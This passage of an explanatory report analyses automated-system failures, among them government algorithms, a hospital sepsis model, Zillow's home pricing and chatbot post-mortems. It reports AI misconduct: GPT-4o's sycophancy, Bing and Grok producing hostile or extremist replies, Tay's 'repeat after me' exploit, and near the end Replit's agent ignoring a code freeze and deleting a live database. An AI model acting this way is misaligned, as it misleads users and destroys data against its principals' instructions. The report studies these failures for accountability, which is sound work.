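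Ofqual had tested the model on data from 2019, for which it had the real results. Even in the subjects where the model did best, about one pupil in three got a different grade from the one they had earned, though usually only one grade out. The test also overstated the model's accuracy, because no teacher rankings existed for 2019, so Ofqual ranked the pupils by their actual exam marks. Ordinary marking is imprecise too, although pupils can at least influence an exam grade by what they write. Ofqual's earlier research had found that in some essay subjects two qualified examiners could easily disagree about a grade.

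Nearly 40 per cent of the A-level results published on 13 August were lower than the teachers' grades. Parliament's education committee had warned in July that the system could be unfair to some groups of pupils and had asked Ofqual to publish the model. A much plainer warning came from Scotland, which had used a similar method and where the government withdrew the lowered grades on 11 August after a week of protests. Williamson went ahead in England two days later, with a hasty promise that pupils could appeal on the basis of their mock exams, and abandoned the system on 17 August.

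The private schools' advantage is the part of this case closest to a system accident. Exempting small classes and asking teachers for predictions were both sensible, but together they favoured pupils who were already better off. But Ofqual had all the data it needed to see this before results day, and the main harm did not depend on the exemption. A formula that fixes how many pupils at a school can get each grade will give some of them the wrong grade every time it runs.

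### Should a fixed rule count as an AI failure?

Which of the four cases to count depends on the purpose of the count. Someone studying how organisations go wrong when they automate decisions should include all four, because choices about testing, appeals and human checks matter whatever the software contains. Someone studying trained models should leave out Robodebt and MiDAS. Anyone with a calculator and the tax record could repeat Robodebt's calculation of a particular debt and see how it was reached. The English model is an intermediate case because it estimated its numbers from past results, but used a published formula that statisticians could criticise line by line.

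The Dutch case is therefore the only one here that tests whether a trained model makes failures harder to explain, and the model did so to some extent. The office had not documented its training of the model before March 2016, so the data-protection authority could not check the tax authority's statement that the nationality indicator dated from 2013. Caseworkers didn't know why they had received a file. But the model produced scorecards that listed each indicator and its points, which is far more than anyone can get from a large neural network.

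### Applying the five questions

| Question | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch benefits | English grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Cabinet approved the scheme in 2015 | The agency let software decide fraud from 2013 | The benefits office chose all-or-nothing in 2009 | Williamson set the spread of grades in March 2020; Ofqual chose the model |
| Warning | Yes, legal advice in 2014 | Missing | Yes, from 2004 onwards | Yes, from MPs in July and Scotland in August |
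| Combination | Harm in ordinary operation | Harm in ordinary operation, perhaps worse because of a data fault | Harm in ordinary operation, with some unplanned effects | Harm in ordinary operation |
| Understanding | Yes | Yes, for anyone who checked a sample | Yes for the rule, partly for the model | Yes |
| Slack | Four years | Nearly two years | More than ten years | Months before the results, hours after them |

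All four were latent-condition accidents. MiDAS qualifies even though no warning is known, because it did its damage in ordinary operation. The English case had the tightest coupling, since universities were filling places on the morning of the results and some pupils lost theirs before the government reversed its decision. But the failure was easy to follow, as with a dam, so it was not a system accident.

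### Do inquiries find decisions because they look for them?

Readers should be suspicious that all four verdicts agree, because governments set up inquiries to find out who was responsible, and What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find applies to judges and members of parliament as well as to safety engineers. The Dutch inquiry was instructed to concentrate on ministers and senior officials, and its remit left out junior staff and the use of nationality in risk profiles. With that remit, it could hardly have concluded that the trouble began in the model. The NACC's task was even narrower, as it had to decide whether six particular people were corrupt.

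Hindsight can change how much weight an investigator gives a document, but the important documents were written before the harm occurred. The 2014 legal advice was about the Robodebt proposal itself and reached officials who were working on it at the time, so it was not one routine report among many.

Some of the Dutch warnings are weaker than they seem when listed together. The Council of State comments on many bills, and a hardship clause is a fairly ordinary suggestion. The government's lawyer preferred individual assessment in 2009, but he also called the strict approach arguable, and the courts accepted it for ten years. An official who read those rulings in 2013 had some reason to think the office was acting lawfully. By 2017 that belief was much harder to justify, because the national ombudsman and the office's own technical coordinator had both described what was happening to parents.

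Some evidence also suggests that these investigations could reach other conclusions. The NACC cleared four of the six people it examined, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister. Michigan's agency reversed most of the cases it reopened, although it wasn't looking for culprits. The Dutch inquiry was told to study individuals but also blamed parliament and the courts. A second inquiry, the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concluded that all three branches of the state had been blind to people and the law.

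The analysis so far does not account for how the cases were chosen. A government is unlikely to appoint a royal commission after a strange interaction that engineers fix the same day. It appoints one after a scandal, usually one that went on for years despite complaints, and a failure that lasts for years nearly always involves both slack and warnings. The four verdicts are fairly secure individually, but they are poor evidence of how often automated government decisions fail in this way.

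## Outside validation and company filings: the Epic sepsis model and Zillow Offers

Failures at private companies rarely lead to a public inquiry, so outsiders usually rely on other evidence. For the Epic model, which predicts sepsis in American hospitals, that evidence comes from researchers who compared its scores with what happened to patients. For Zillow Offers, a home-buying business that lost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021, it comes mainly from what the company told investors and what investors later alleged in court.

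### The 2021 test of the sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4 per cent rise in mortality. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. The model is a fairly simple weighted formula, but it was opaque to hospitals because Epic treated it as proprietary.

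Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the Epic sepsis model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. They left out stays in which the model could have alerted staff, so that its alerts could not affect the treatment they were measuring. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 per cent.

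The model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic's own documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. The model therefore ranks 63 of every 100 such pairs correctly, which is different from being right about 63 per cent of patients.

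The AUC doesn't show how many patients a hospital would miss, because that depends on the score at which the hospital sets its alarm. At the threshold Michigan Medicine used, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. It would still have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, 18 per cent of the total. Staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

### How an evaluation can flatter a model

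Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis during a hospital stay without showing when it began. An evaluation that uses only codes may therefore count a high score as a correct prediction even if the model produced it after doctors had started treatment.

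The model's inputs can cause a similar problem. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection.

Suppose doctors order antibiotics for half the sepsis patients before the official time of onset, and for nobody else. Suppose also that a model gives the top score to anyone with an antibiotic order and uses no other information. When the model ranks a sepsis patient against a patient without sepsis, there is a 50 per cent chance that the sepsis patient has an order, and the ranking is then always correct. Otherwise the ranking is random and is correct half the time. The model's AUC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, close to the bottom of Epic's range, although its scores give doctors no new information.

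The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 adults in which the Epic model looked accurate when researchers included predictions made after clinicians had already suspected sepsis and tested or treated patients for it.

### Later evaluations and the revised model

Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. Some of the variation depends on the patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

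In 2022, Epic released a second version, which uses a different kind of model trained on clinical signs of sepsis. Hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version did better at every site, and its results were in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic itself had found.

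False alarms are still a problem. When the researchers set the alarm at each site to catch 60 per cent of cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Finding one case that would begin within the next 12 hours took 21 to 35 alerts. The threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of cases also varied widely. A score of 20 would have set off the alarm at Michigan, where the threshold was 14, but not at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, where it was 37.

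The study also had to leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model isn't reliable for them. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so an alarm that catches 60 per cent of the remaining cases catches only about 42 per cent of the total. The study's definition of sepsis required a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it could not count patients whose sepsis was never treated.

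At one site, the old version had an AUC of 0.84, slightly higher than Epic had claimed. The 2021 result is therefore better evidence that hospitals could not rely on figures from elsewhere, and that each needed to run its own test, than that Epic's figures were wrong everywhere. Wong and colleagues cite research showing that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing them locally. In August 2025, more than 100 health organisations were still using the old version.

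### The end of Zillow Offers

Zillow is an American property website known for the Zestimate, its automated estimate of a home's value. In 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, which bought homes, renovated them and resold them. Software produced a first estimate of each home's value and analysts adjusted it. Zillow wanted to earn its money from fees, so it aimed to stay within 2 per cent of breaking even. This required accurate forecasts of prices three to six months ahead.

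On 2 November 2021 Zillow Group (2021) announced that it was closing Zillow Offers and planned to cut about a quarter of its staff. It reduced the stated value of its unsold homes by about $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get, and predicted a further loss of $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. *Zillow to kill its iBuying program* (Blake, 2021) put the cut at about 1,605 jobs, but a quarter of the roughly 8,000 employees reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) would be about 2,000.

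Zillow bought 1,856 homes in the first quarter of 2021, 3,805 in the second and 9,680 in the third. It sold only 3,032 in the third quarter, according to Michigan Public (2021).

In the earnings call that Zillow Group (2021) held the same day, chief executive Rich Barton blamed the company's price forecasts, which he said had been wrong in both directions by more than the company had thought possible. Zillow had made 5.76 per cent on its homes in the second quarter, before interest, and expected to lose 5 to 7 per cent in the fourth. Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, said the forecasts had not kept up with rapidly rising prices early in the year. Price growth then slowed sharply. Prices were still rising, but a buyer can lose money if the price it paid assumed faster growth.

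Investors who sued Zillow instead allege, in their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), that managers deliberately overpaid for homes. Early in 2021 Zillow was making more than it wanted on each home but buying too few, and a senior manager reportedly called the shortfall "code red". Zillow then began "Project Ketchup", a plan to catch up with its rival Opendoor, and added up to 7 per cent to the prices its software and analysts had suggested. Employees complained that the company was paying too much, but managers largely ignored them or told them that the model was working as intended. Much of this comes from newspaper interviews with unnamed staff, although the investors' lawyers also spoke to five former employees.

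The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Parker said on the call that Zillow had decided to buy more homes after its first-quarter results, when its forecasts were lagging behind the market. A former data scientist told the lawyers that Zillow had concluded it was underestimating price growth. If the software was valuing homes 7 per cent too low, adding 7 per cent would only have brought the offers up to the market price. But the same addition would become an overpayment once price growth slowed or the software's valuations caught up with the market.

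Zillow introduced a version of the Zestimate in June 2021 that reacted faster to the market. If managers kept an addition they had designed for the slower version, they would have corrected the same error twice, much as the lender's repayment model did after the income team improved its estimates. Only Zillow's pricing records could show whether this happened.

Renovation delays made the losses worse. Zillow blamed shortages of labour and supplies, but the investors allege that it had cut contractors' pay and the amount of work on each home until many refused its jobs. The complaint cites a report that holding a home cost Zillow about $225 a day, so a three-month delay would cost about $20,000 per home. Delays also forced Zillow to predict prices further ahead.

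### Why accurate offers can lose money

A buyer whose price forecasts are right on average can still lose money, because owners are more likely to accept offers that are too high. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, since the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the value most.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Zillow makes offers on 100 homes that would each sell for $300,000 on the open market. It offers exactly $300,000 for 80 of them, $320,000 for ten and $280,000 for the other ten. The average offer matches the market price. But the owners know what their homes are worth and sell to Zillow only if it offers more. Zillow therefore buys the ten homes it overvalued and loses $20,000 on each, or $200,000 in total.

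Zillow's public evidence for its accuracy could not have revealed this, because it covered only homes that Zillow didn't buy. In February 2021 its chief analytics officer said that when owners refused an offer and sold elsewhere, the sale price was within 1 per cent of the offer. In the example, the 90 refused offers average about $297,800, which is also within 1 per cent of the sale price.

The selection effect may well have been strong, because Barton said that only about 10 per cent of serious sellers accepted. But owners had been able to refuse offers since 2018, including in the profitable quarters, so selection alone can't explain why the losses came when they did. It could, however, have made raising offers more expensive. If Zillow adds $5,000 to every offer in the example, the 80 owners who had been offered exactly the market price accept as well. Zillow then buys 90 homes and loses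 $25,000 on ten of them and $5,000 on the other 80, or $650,000 in total. Real pricing errors are spread more evenly, so purchases would rise more gradually.

### What filings and lawsuits leave out

Both sides had reasons to prefer their own explanation. Blaming an unpredictable market is safer for executives than saying they hid a decision from shareholders. Investors suing for fraud need to show that the company misled them, so a hidden decision helps their case more than a bad forecast. According to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, investors had blamed unpredictable prices and shortages of labour and supplies in an earlier complaint, much as Zillow did. They turned to the price additions after newspapers reported on them.

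The courts have not decided whether the investors' allegations are true. *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024) allowed the investors to sue as a group, and an appeals court upheld the order in September 2025. Zillow Group (2026) took the case to the Supreme Court in June. Still, Zillow argued on appeal that it had not revealed its manual price additions until later in November 2021, which suggests it doesn't dispute having used them.

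### Applying the test to both failures

| Question | Sepsis model | Zillow Offers |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Epic relied on billing codes; who approved the model at each hospital is missing | Managers chose in spring 2021 to buy faster |
| Warning | Missing before 2021; the Michigan study afterwards | Alleged complaints from staff |
| Combination | Errors in ordinary operation | Overpaying was enough for a loss; volume and delays made it larger |
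| Understanding | Yes, for a hospital that compared scores with outcomes | Yes, by comparing purchase prices with resale prices |
| Slack | Hours for a patient, years for a hospital | Months, though signed contracts limited it |

A validation gap alone doesn't justify classifying the sepsis model as a latent-condition accident. The 2021 study shows that the model often failed on ordinary patients, which makes a system accident unlikely. It doesn't show that anyone came to harm, because a doctor may recognise sepsis without an alert. The 2026 study was not designed to measure deaths either. Comparing scores with outcomes also can't show why a particular hospital bought the model, or whether anyone there had asked for a local test.

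The sepsis model is therefore better described as a latent condition without a documented accident. That could change if a patient died after a missed alert at a hospital that had kept the old version. The Michigan study described this specific model's weakness, so it would count as a warning if it had reached someone at the hospital who could act on it. The hospital would have a good defence if it had tested the model on its own patients and found that it worked well.

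Zillow Offers was a latent-condition accident rather than a system accident, because Zillow had months to notice and intervene. Several ordinary pressures did interact, as faster buying lengthened the renovation queue and a longer queue made forecasting harder. In early October, analysts at the bank RBC concluded from property listings that Zillow had paid too much for many homes around Phoenix. Zillow stopped signing new contracts two weeks later, although it still had to complete thousands of purchases it had agreed to.

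This verdict is less secure than those on the government systems, because the evidence of a warning is second-hand and no court has tested it. But it doesn't depend entirely on the warning, because Parker's account shows that managers sped up buying while they knew their forecasts were unreliable, which was obviously dangerous. Zillow would become a mixed case if its pricing records showed that the company had corrected the same error twice without noticing and would otherwise have avoided the large losses.

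## Developers' post-mortems of public chatbots, from Tay to Bing Chat and after

When a public chatbot misbehaves, its developer usually explains the failure to users within days. The developer decides how much to tell them, whereas Zillow's executives had to explain their losses to investors who could sue. A post-mortem, an organisation's own written account of how one of its systems failed, can describe training and testing that no outsider saw, but it can also leave out warnings that would embarrass the company. Reporters have since found enough other evidence to check parts of what Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI wrote about their chatbots.

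### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that wrote like a young American, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016). Within 24 hours Tay was posting racist and sexist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline.

Some of the abuse involved no learning, because a user who tweeted "repeat after me" could make Tay publish whatever followed (The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, 2016). But eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay as first parroting users and later producing offensive posts of its own. It is unclear how much of the abuse was of each kind. The repeat function is easy to understand and remove, but explaining the posts Tay composed itself would require knowing what it had learned and from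 whom.

In its first statement, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". A day later, in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft's research chief Peter Lee wrote that the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He took full responsibility for not foreseeing it. Microsoft had some grounds for confidence because its similar chatbot XiaoIce had been running in China since 2014 and had millions of users, according to Santa Clara University. But as with Epic's sepsis model, good results in one setting were weak evidence that results would be good in another.

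Microsoft chose to release Tay, a bot that would repeat strangers' words on Twitter under the company's name. No warning has come to light, but one hostile user and one feature were enough to cause the harm, and hostile users are a normal part of Twitter. Tay was therefore a latent-condition accident, even though users provoked it on purpose.

Lee had promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious users. On 30 March the company accidentally put Tay back online during testing, and the chatbot posted about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. The second release is better evidence of weak controls than the first because Microsoft already knew what could happen.

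### Bing Chat

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine and let a limited group of people try it. In some long conversations, it became hostile or called itself Sydney, an internal code name. After a week, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that sessions of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or provoke replies outside its "designed tone".

Microsoft suggested two reasons. A very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. These could reinforce each other. A chatbot composes each reply from the conversation so far, so an angry reply becomes part of the input for the next one. If the user also answers angrily, the model has even more angry text to copy.

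Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations and later gave the limit as six turns, well short of the length at which it had reported trouble. Shorter conversations would prevent the problem whichever explanation was right, so the limit's success couldn't confirm either one.

Microsoft's post left out complaints from an earlier trial. On 23 November 2022, a user in India wrote on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot Sydney had told her "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not authenticate the replies but found them similar to replies other users received in February. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing and that it had begun testing earlier models in India in late 2020.

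In *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, Matsakis (2023) reports that another forum user wanted the bot "removed or fixed completely". A customer service representative asked whether the complaint was about Bing. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible for Bing, first said there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type" and later conceded that his team had missed some cases. A reader posted a fuller version of Parakhin's remarks on the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus. In that version, Parakhin adds that the team had been focusing on accuracy, security and "RAI issues" (responsible AI).

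The forum complaints described the weakness but apparently never reached anyone who could delay the launch, so they don't quite meet the test for a warning. OpenAI, which supplied the underlying model, was better placed to warn Microsoft. The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had told Microsoft it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange responses.

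More evidence emerged in April 2026, when The New Yorker reported that Microsoft had released an early version in India without completing a required safety review. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes the passage. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in the Indian tests, then confirmed it after the article appeared.

Bing Chat's failure was a latent-condition accident if the reports of OpenAI's warning are accurate. Long conversations were an ordinary use of the product, and testers had already run into the problem, although Parakhin called the hostile conversations a "genuine surprise". The harm was mostly distress, which makes this a borderline incident.

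### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users quickly complained that the chatbot had become sycophantic, flattering them and telling them what they wanted to hear. When one person mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

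OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the most detailed of these post-mortems. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had called the company's first explanation "relatively thin", compared this one to a good report on a service outage.

OpenAI starts an update with a model already trained on large amounts of text. It trains the model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to give answers that score highly on a set of reward signals. These signals cover qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer, and engineers decide how much weight each gets. They test many small changes separately, combine them in one model and evaluate it before launch.

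The April changes were meant to make better use of memory, user feedback and recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have produced the flattery by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old reward signals rate an honest reply 5 points above a flattering one, and that each of three changes cuts the lead by 2. The honest reply leads by 3 points after one change and by 1 after two. After all three, the flattering reply leads by 1, so training begins to favour flattery.

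This resembles the lender's three updates, except that each of the lender's changes was harmless until all three were in place. In this example, each change pushes the model towards flattery, and a test of flattery could detect the first 2-point shift. OpenAI had no such test in its launch process, although it had researchers working on related problems. Its changes could therefore have looked harmless only because no launch test measured flattery.

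There are other reasons to doubt that the combination was necessary. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the company's teams identified one cause, having given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. The March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and chief executive Sam Altman complained about "the last couple of" updates. If the model already flattered people before the April changes, combining those changes can explain only why the flattery got worse.

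### The testers' doubts

The April model, known inside OpenAI as HH, had done well in the formal evaluations and in an A/B test, which compares the responses of users given the new version with those of other users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return the next day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and said it felt off.

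Accounts differ on how specific the team's concerns were. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during this hands-on testing, though some testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Three employees told the reporters that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. A written discussion of this model's excessive praise would meet the test for a warning if it reached the people deciding on the launch, but a vague feeling would not. The employees spoke months later, after several families had sued OpenAI over deaths, so they may remember the concern as clearer than it was. The channel's dated messages should settle the question.

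In both accounts, OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts but released it because the users in the trial liked it. OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the March version on Monday, which took about a day.

The GPT-4o update was a latent-condition accident. An unexpected interaction may have occurred during training, but it was over before the release, and testers who used the finished model had noticed that something was wrong. The lender, by contrast, never saw its three changes working together until they harmed people. OpenAI could strengthen the case for a mixed verdict by retraining the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and showing that the flattery appeared only when all the changes were present.

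It is hard to say how much harm the update did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. But these cases were not limited to the few days when HH was running, and the version OpenAI restored had a milder form of the same fault. In March, Altman had received puzzling emails from people who believed the chatbot understood them as nobody else had. He asked colleagues to look into them, so the company had some sign of trouble before it released HH.

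### Grok

Grok is the chatbot that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs on the social network X. Its worst failures of 2025 involved the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each user's message.

On 14 May Grok began adding claims about "white genocide" in South Africa to unrelated answers, including one about a baseball player's salary. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt and admitted that someone had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that someone deleted many of the replies and that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

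The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February. So by May the company had good reason to know that an employee could change Grok's instructions without approval. That makes the May failure a latent-condition accident for the company, although whoever changed the prompt probably did so on purpose.

In a worse failure in July, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a software update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had accidentally restored retired instructions. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, so by its own timings they continued for at least three more hours.

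xAI then ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which ones matter. It traced the behaviour to instructions telling Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of a post and to keep its replies engaging. Under these instructions, Grok copied extremist views from the posts it was answering. Microsoft had offered only a belief about why Bing turned hostile, so this is better evidence, though xAI named the lines without publishing the test results.

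xAI's explanation also leaves out something important. On 6 July, the day before the faulty update, the company had published new instructions telling Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, this followed Musk's public complaint in June about one of Grok's answers on political violence. The retired instruction that xAI blamed was not very different from one it had just approved.

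Musk's explanations didn't quite match the company's. On 9 July he said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later, according to Maginative (2025), he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but "too much garbage" was coming in from the underlying model. Both explanations could be partly right, since an instruction can bring out something the model learned in training. But if Musk was right about the model, removing the instructions only made the problem less likely to appear.

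The retired instructions were a latent condition, like the obsolete code at Knight Capital. In May xAI had promised checks on employees who edited the prompt, but the July change came through other code. The failure occurred in public view while Grok was answering posts as usual. It was probably a latent-condition accident, but this classification is less certain than the others because xAI has not said who approved the update or how the company tested it.

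The interaction closest to Perrow's idea of a system accident came a week later and did little harm. When users asked the new Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web because it had none, and sometimes found the viral "MechaHitler" meme, according to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025). One failure had become an input to another, as in the hidden feedback loops that Sculley and colleagues described. xAI had plenty of time to intervene, and it adjusted the prompt.

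| Question | Tay | Bing Chat | GPT-4o update | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Microsoft released it to all of Twitter | Microsoft launched it with no short limit on conversations | OpenAI released it despite testers' doubts | xAI released a code update; who approved it is missing |
| Warning | Missing | Reported advice from OpenAI | Reported Slack discussion | Earlier prompt failures, but none known about the retired instructions |
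| Combination | Harm in ordinary operation | Harm in ordinary long conversations | Harm in ordinary operation, perhaps worse because of combined training changes | Harm in ordinary operation once the update was live |
| Understanding | Yes, from its posts | Yes, from the conversations | Yes, testers noticed before release | Yes, from its posts |
| Slack | Less than a day | Months of earlier trials | Time to delay the launch, then days to reverse it | 16 hours |

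### Were these all bad decisions to deploy?

Somebody decided to deploy each of these chatbots, so identifying that decision proves little on its own. The term "deployment-decision accident" is more useful if it covers only failures where the people who approved the release could have waited and either knew about the weakness or could easily have found it.

The GPT-4o update fits this description best, because OpenAI explicitly weighed the testers' doubts against the usage figures. Bing Chat fits if Microsoft received the advice that the Wall Street Journal described. Tay is a weaker example, since nobody has produced a warning from before its launch. On xAI's account, the May Grok failure doesn't fit at all, because the person who changed the prompt bypassed the people who were supposed to approve the change. The problem was that one employee could change the prompt alone.

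### What more testing could have found

Saying that a developer should have tested more is a truism unless the critic can name the test, show that it was available and explain why it would have caught the fault. For the GPT-4o update, a critic can do all three. Anthropic, a rival developer, had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI had already instructed the model to avoid sycophancy in its own guidelines. A larger A/B test would probably have made things worse, because the users in the trial liked the flattering model and adding more of them would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

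Finding the fault would not have guaranteed that OpenAI could correct it. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was an industry-wide problem with no easy fix. OpenAI could still have kept the old version until it had a better one.

Microsoft had not tested Bing in a long, unfriendly conversation. It argued that improving such a new product required public use and "can't be done solely in the lab". That is a reasonable argument for a limited trial, but Microsoft had already held one in India and overlooked complaints from it. xAI could have tested the updated Grok on a few extremist threads before releasing it, using much the same method it later used to find the cause.

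Tay is the hardest case. A tester could try "repeat after me" in a few seconds, but in 2016 would have had to think of it among hundreds of other tricks. Rare faults are also hard to find by repeated testing. If a fault appears at random in one conversation in 1,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has a 37 per cent chance of missing it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Testing 3,000 would cut that to about 5 per cent. But hostile users act deliberately, and once one finds a trick that works, others can copy it within minutes.

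### How companies explain their own failures

Companies have reasons to prefer some explanations of a failure to others. Citing an attack by users puts part of the blame on outsiders, as Microsoft did in its first statement about Tay. It was milder about Bing, writing that the bad replies required "a lot of prompting" and that most people would never see them. A failure sounds harder to foresee if the company attributes it to several interacting changes than if it admits releasing the chatbot despite its testers' doubts. A company that traces a failure to old code can say it has fixed the problem, which is more reassuring than admitting it doesn't know what its model has learned.

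OpenAI's explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy changed several times. On 28 April 2025, one of its model designers blamed a system message with unintended effects, according to VentureBeat (2025). The next day, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. By 2 May it was describing several changes that may have combined, and by November reporters were hearing about a single cause. The explanation probably changed partly because OpenAI learned more, since engineers rarely understand a failure on the first day. But an analyst who had read only the 2 May version would have overestimated the evidence that the changes interacted.

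Admissions that hurt the company deserve more weight than explanations that help it. OpenAI had little to gain by revealing that it had overridden its own testers, and Lee could have kept blaming Twitter users. Analysts should be more cautious about xAI's explanation that an "unauthorized modification" was to blame, which shifts responsibility to an unnamed employee, and about Parakhin's claim that nobody had complained.

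Press accounts may be biased too, because employees who opposed a launch may exaggerate how clearly they objected, and newspapers are more likely to pursue a story about an ignored warning than one about an obscure interaction. Most of the evidence of warnings in these cases came from reporters, while the developers supplied nearly everything known about the mechanisms. The verdicts therefore rest on two sets of sources with opposite biases, and outsiders have not been able to test the companies' technical explanations on the original systems.

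## User and company reports of coding agents that destroyed data

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes software and can run commands on its user's systems, so one mistaken command can erase a company's records in seconds. The customer is often the first to report such a loss. Customers have less reason than developers to play down a failure, but they seldom know how the product works internally, and some of what they report is what the agent told them.

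### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software company founders. In July 2025 he spent about 100 hours building an app for it on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from requests in plain English. He posted as he went, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes many of the posts. On 17 July he was enjoying himself so much that he didn't mind $607.70 in extra charges for three and a half days' work.

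Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, meaning the agent should stop making changes. The project's standing instructions also required the agent to show every proposed change and wait for permission, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. In a post of 18 July, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, Lemkin wrote that the agent had been "constantly ignoring code freezes" and had deleted the live database the day before.

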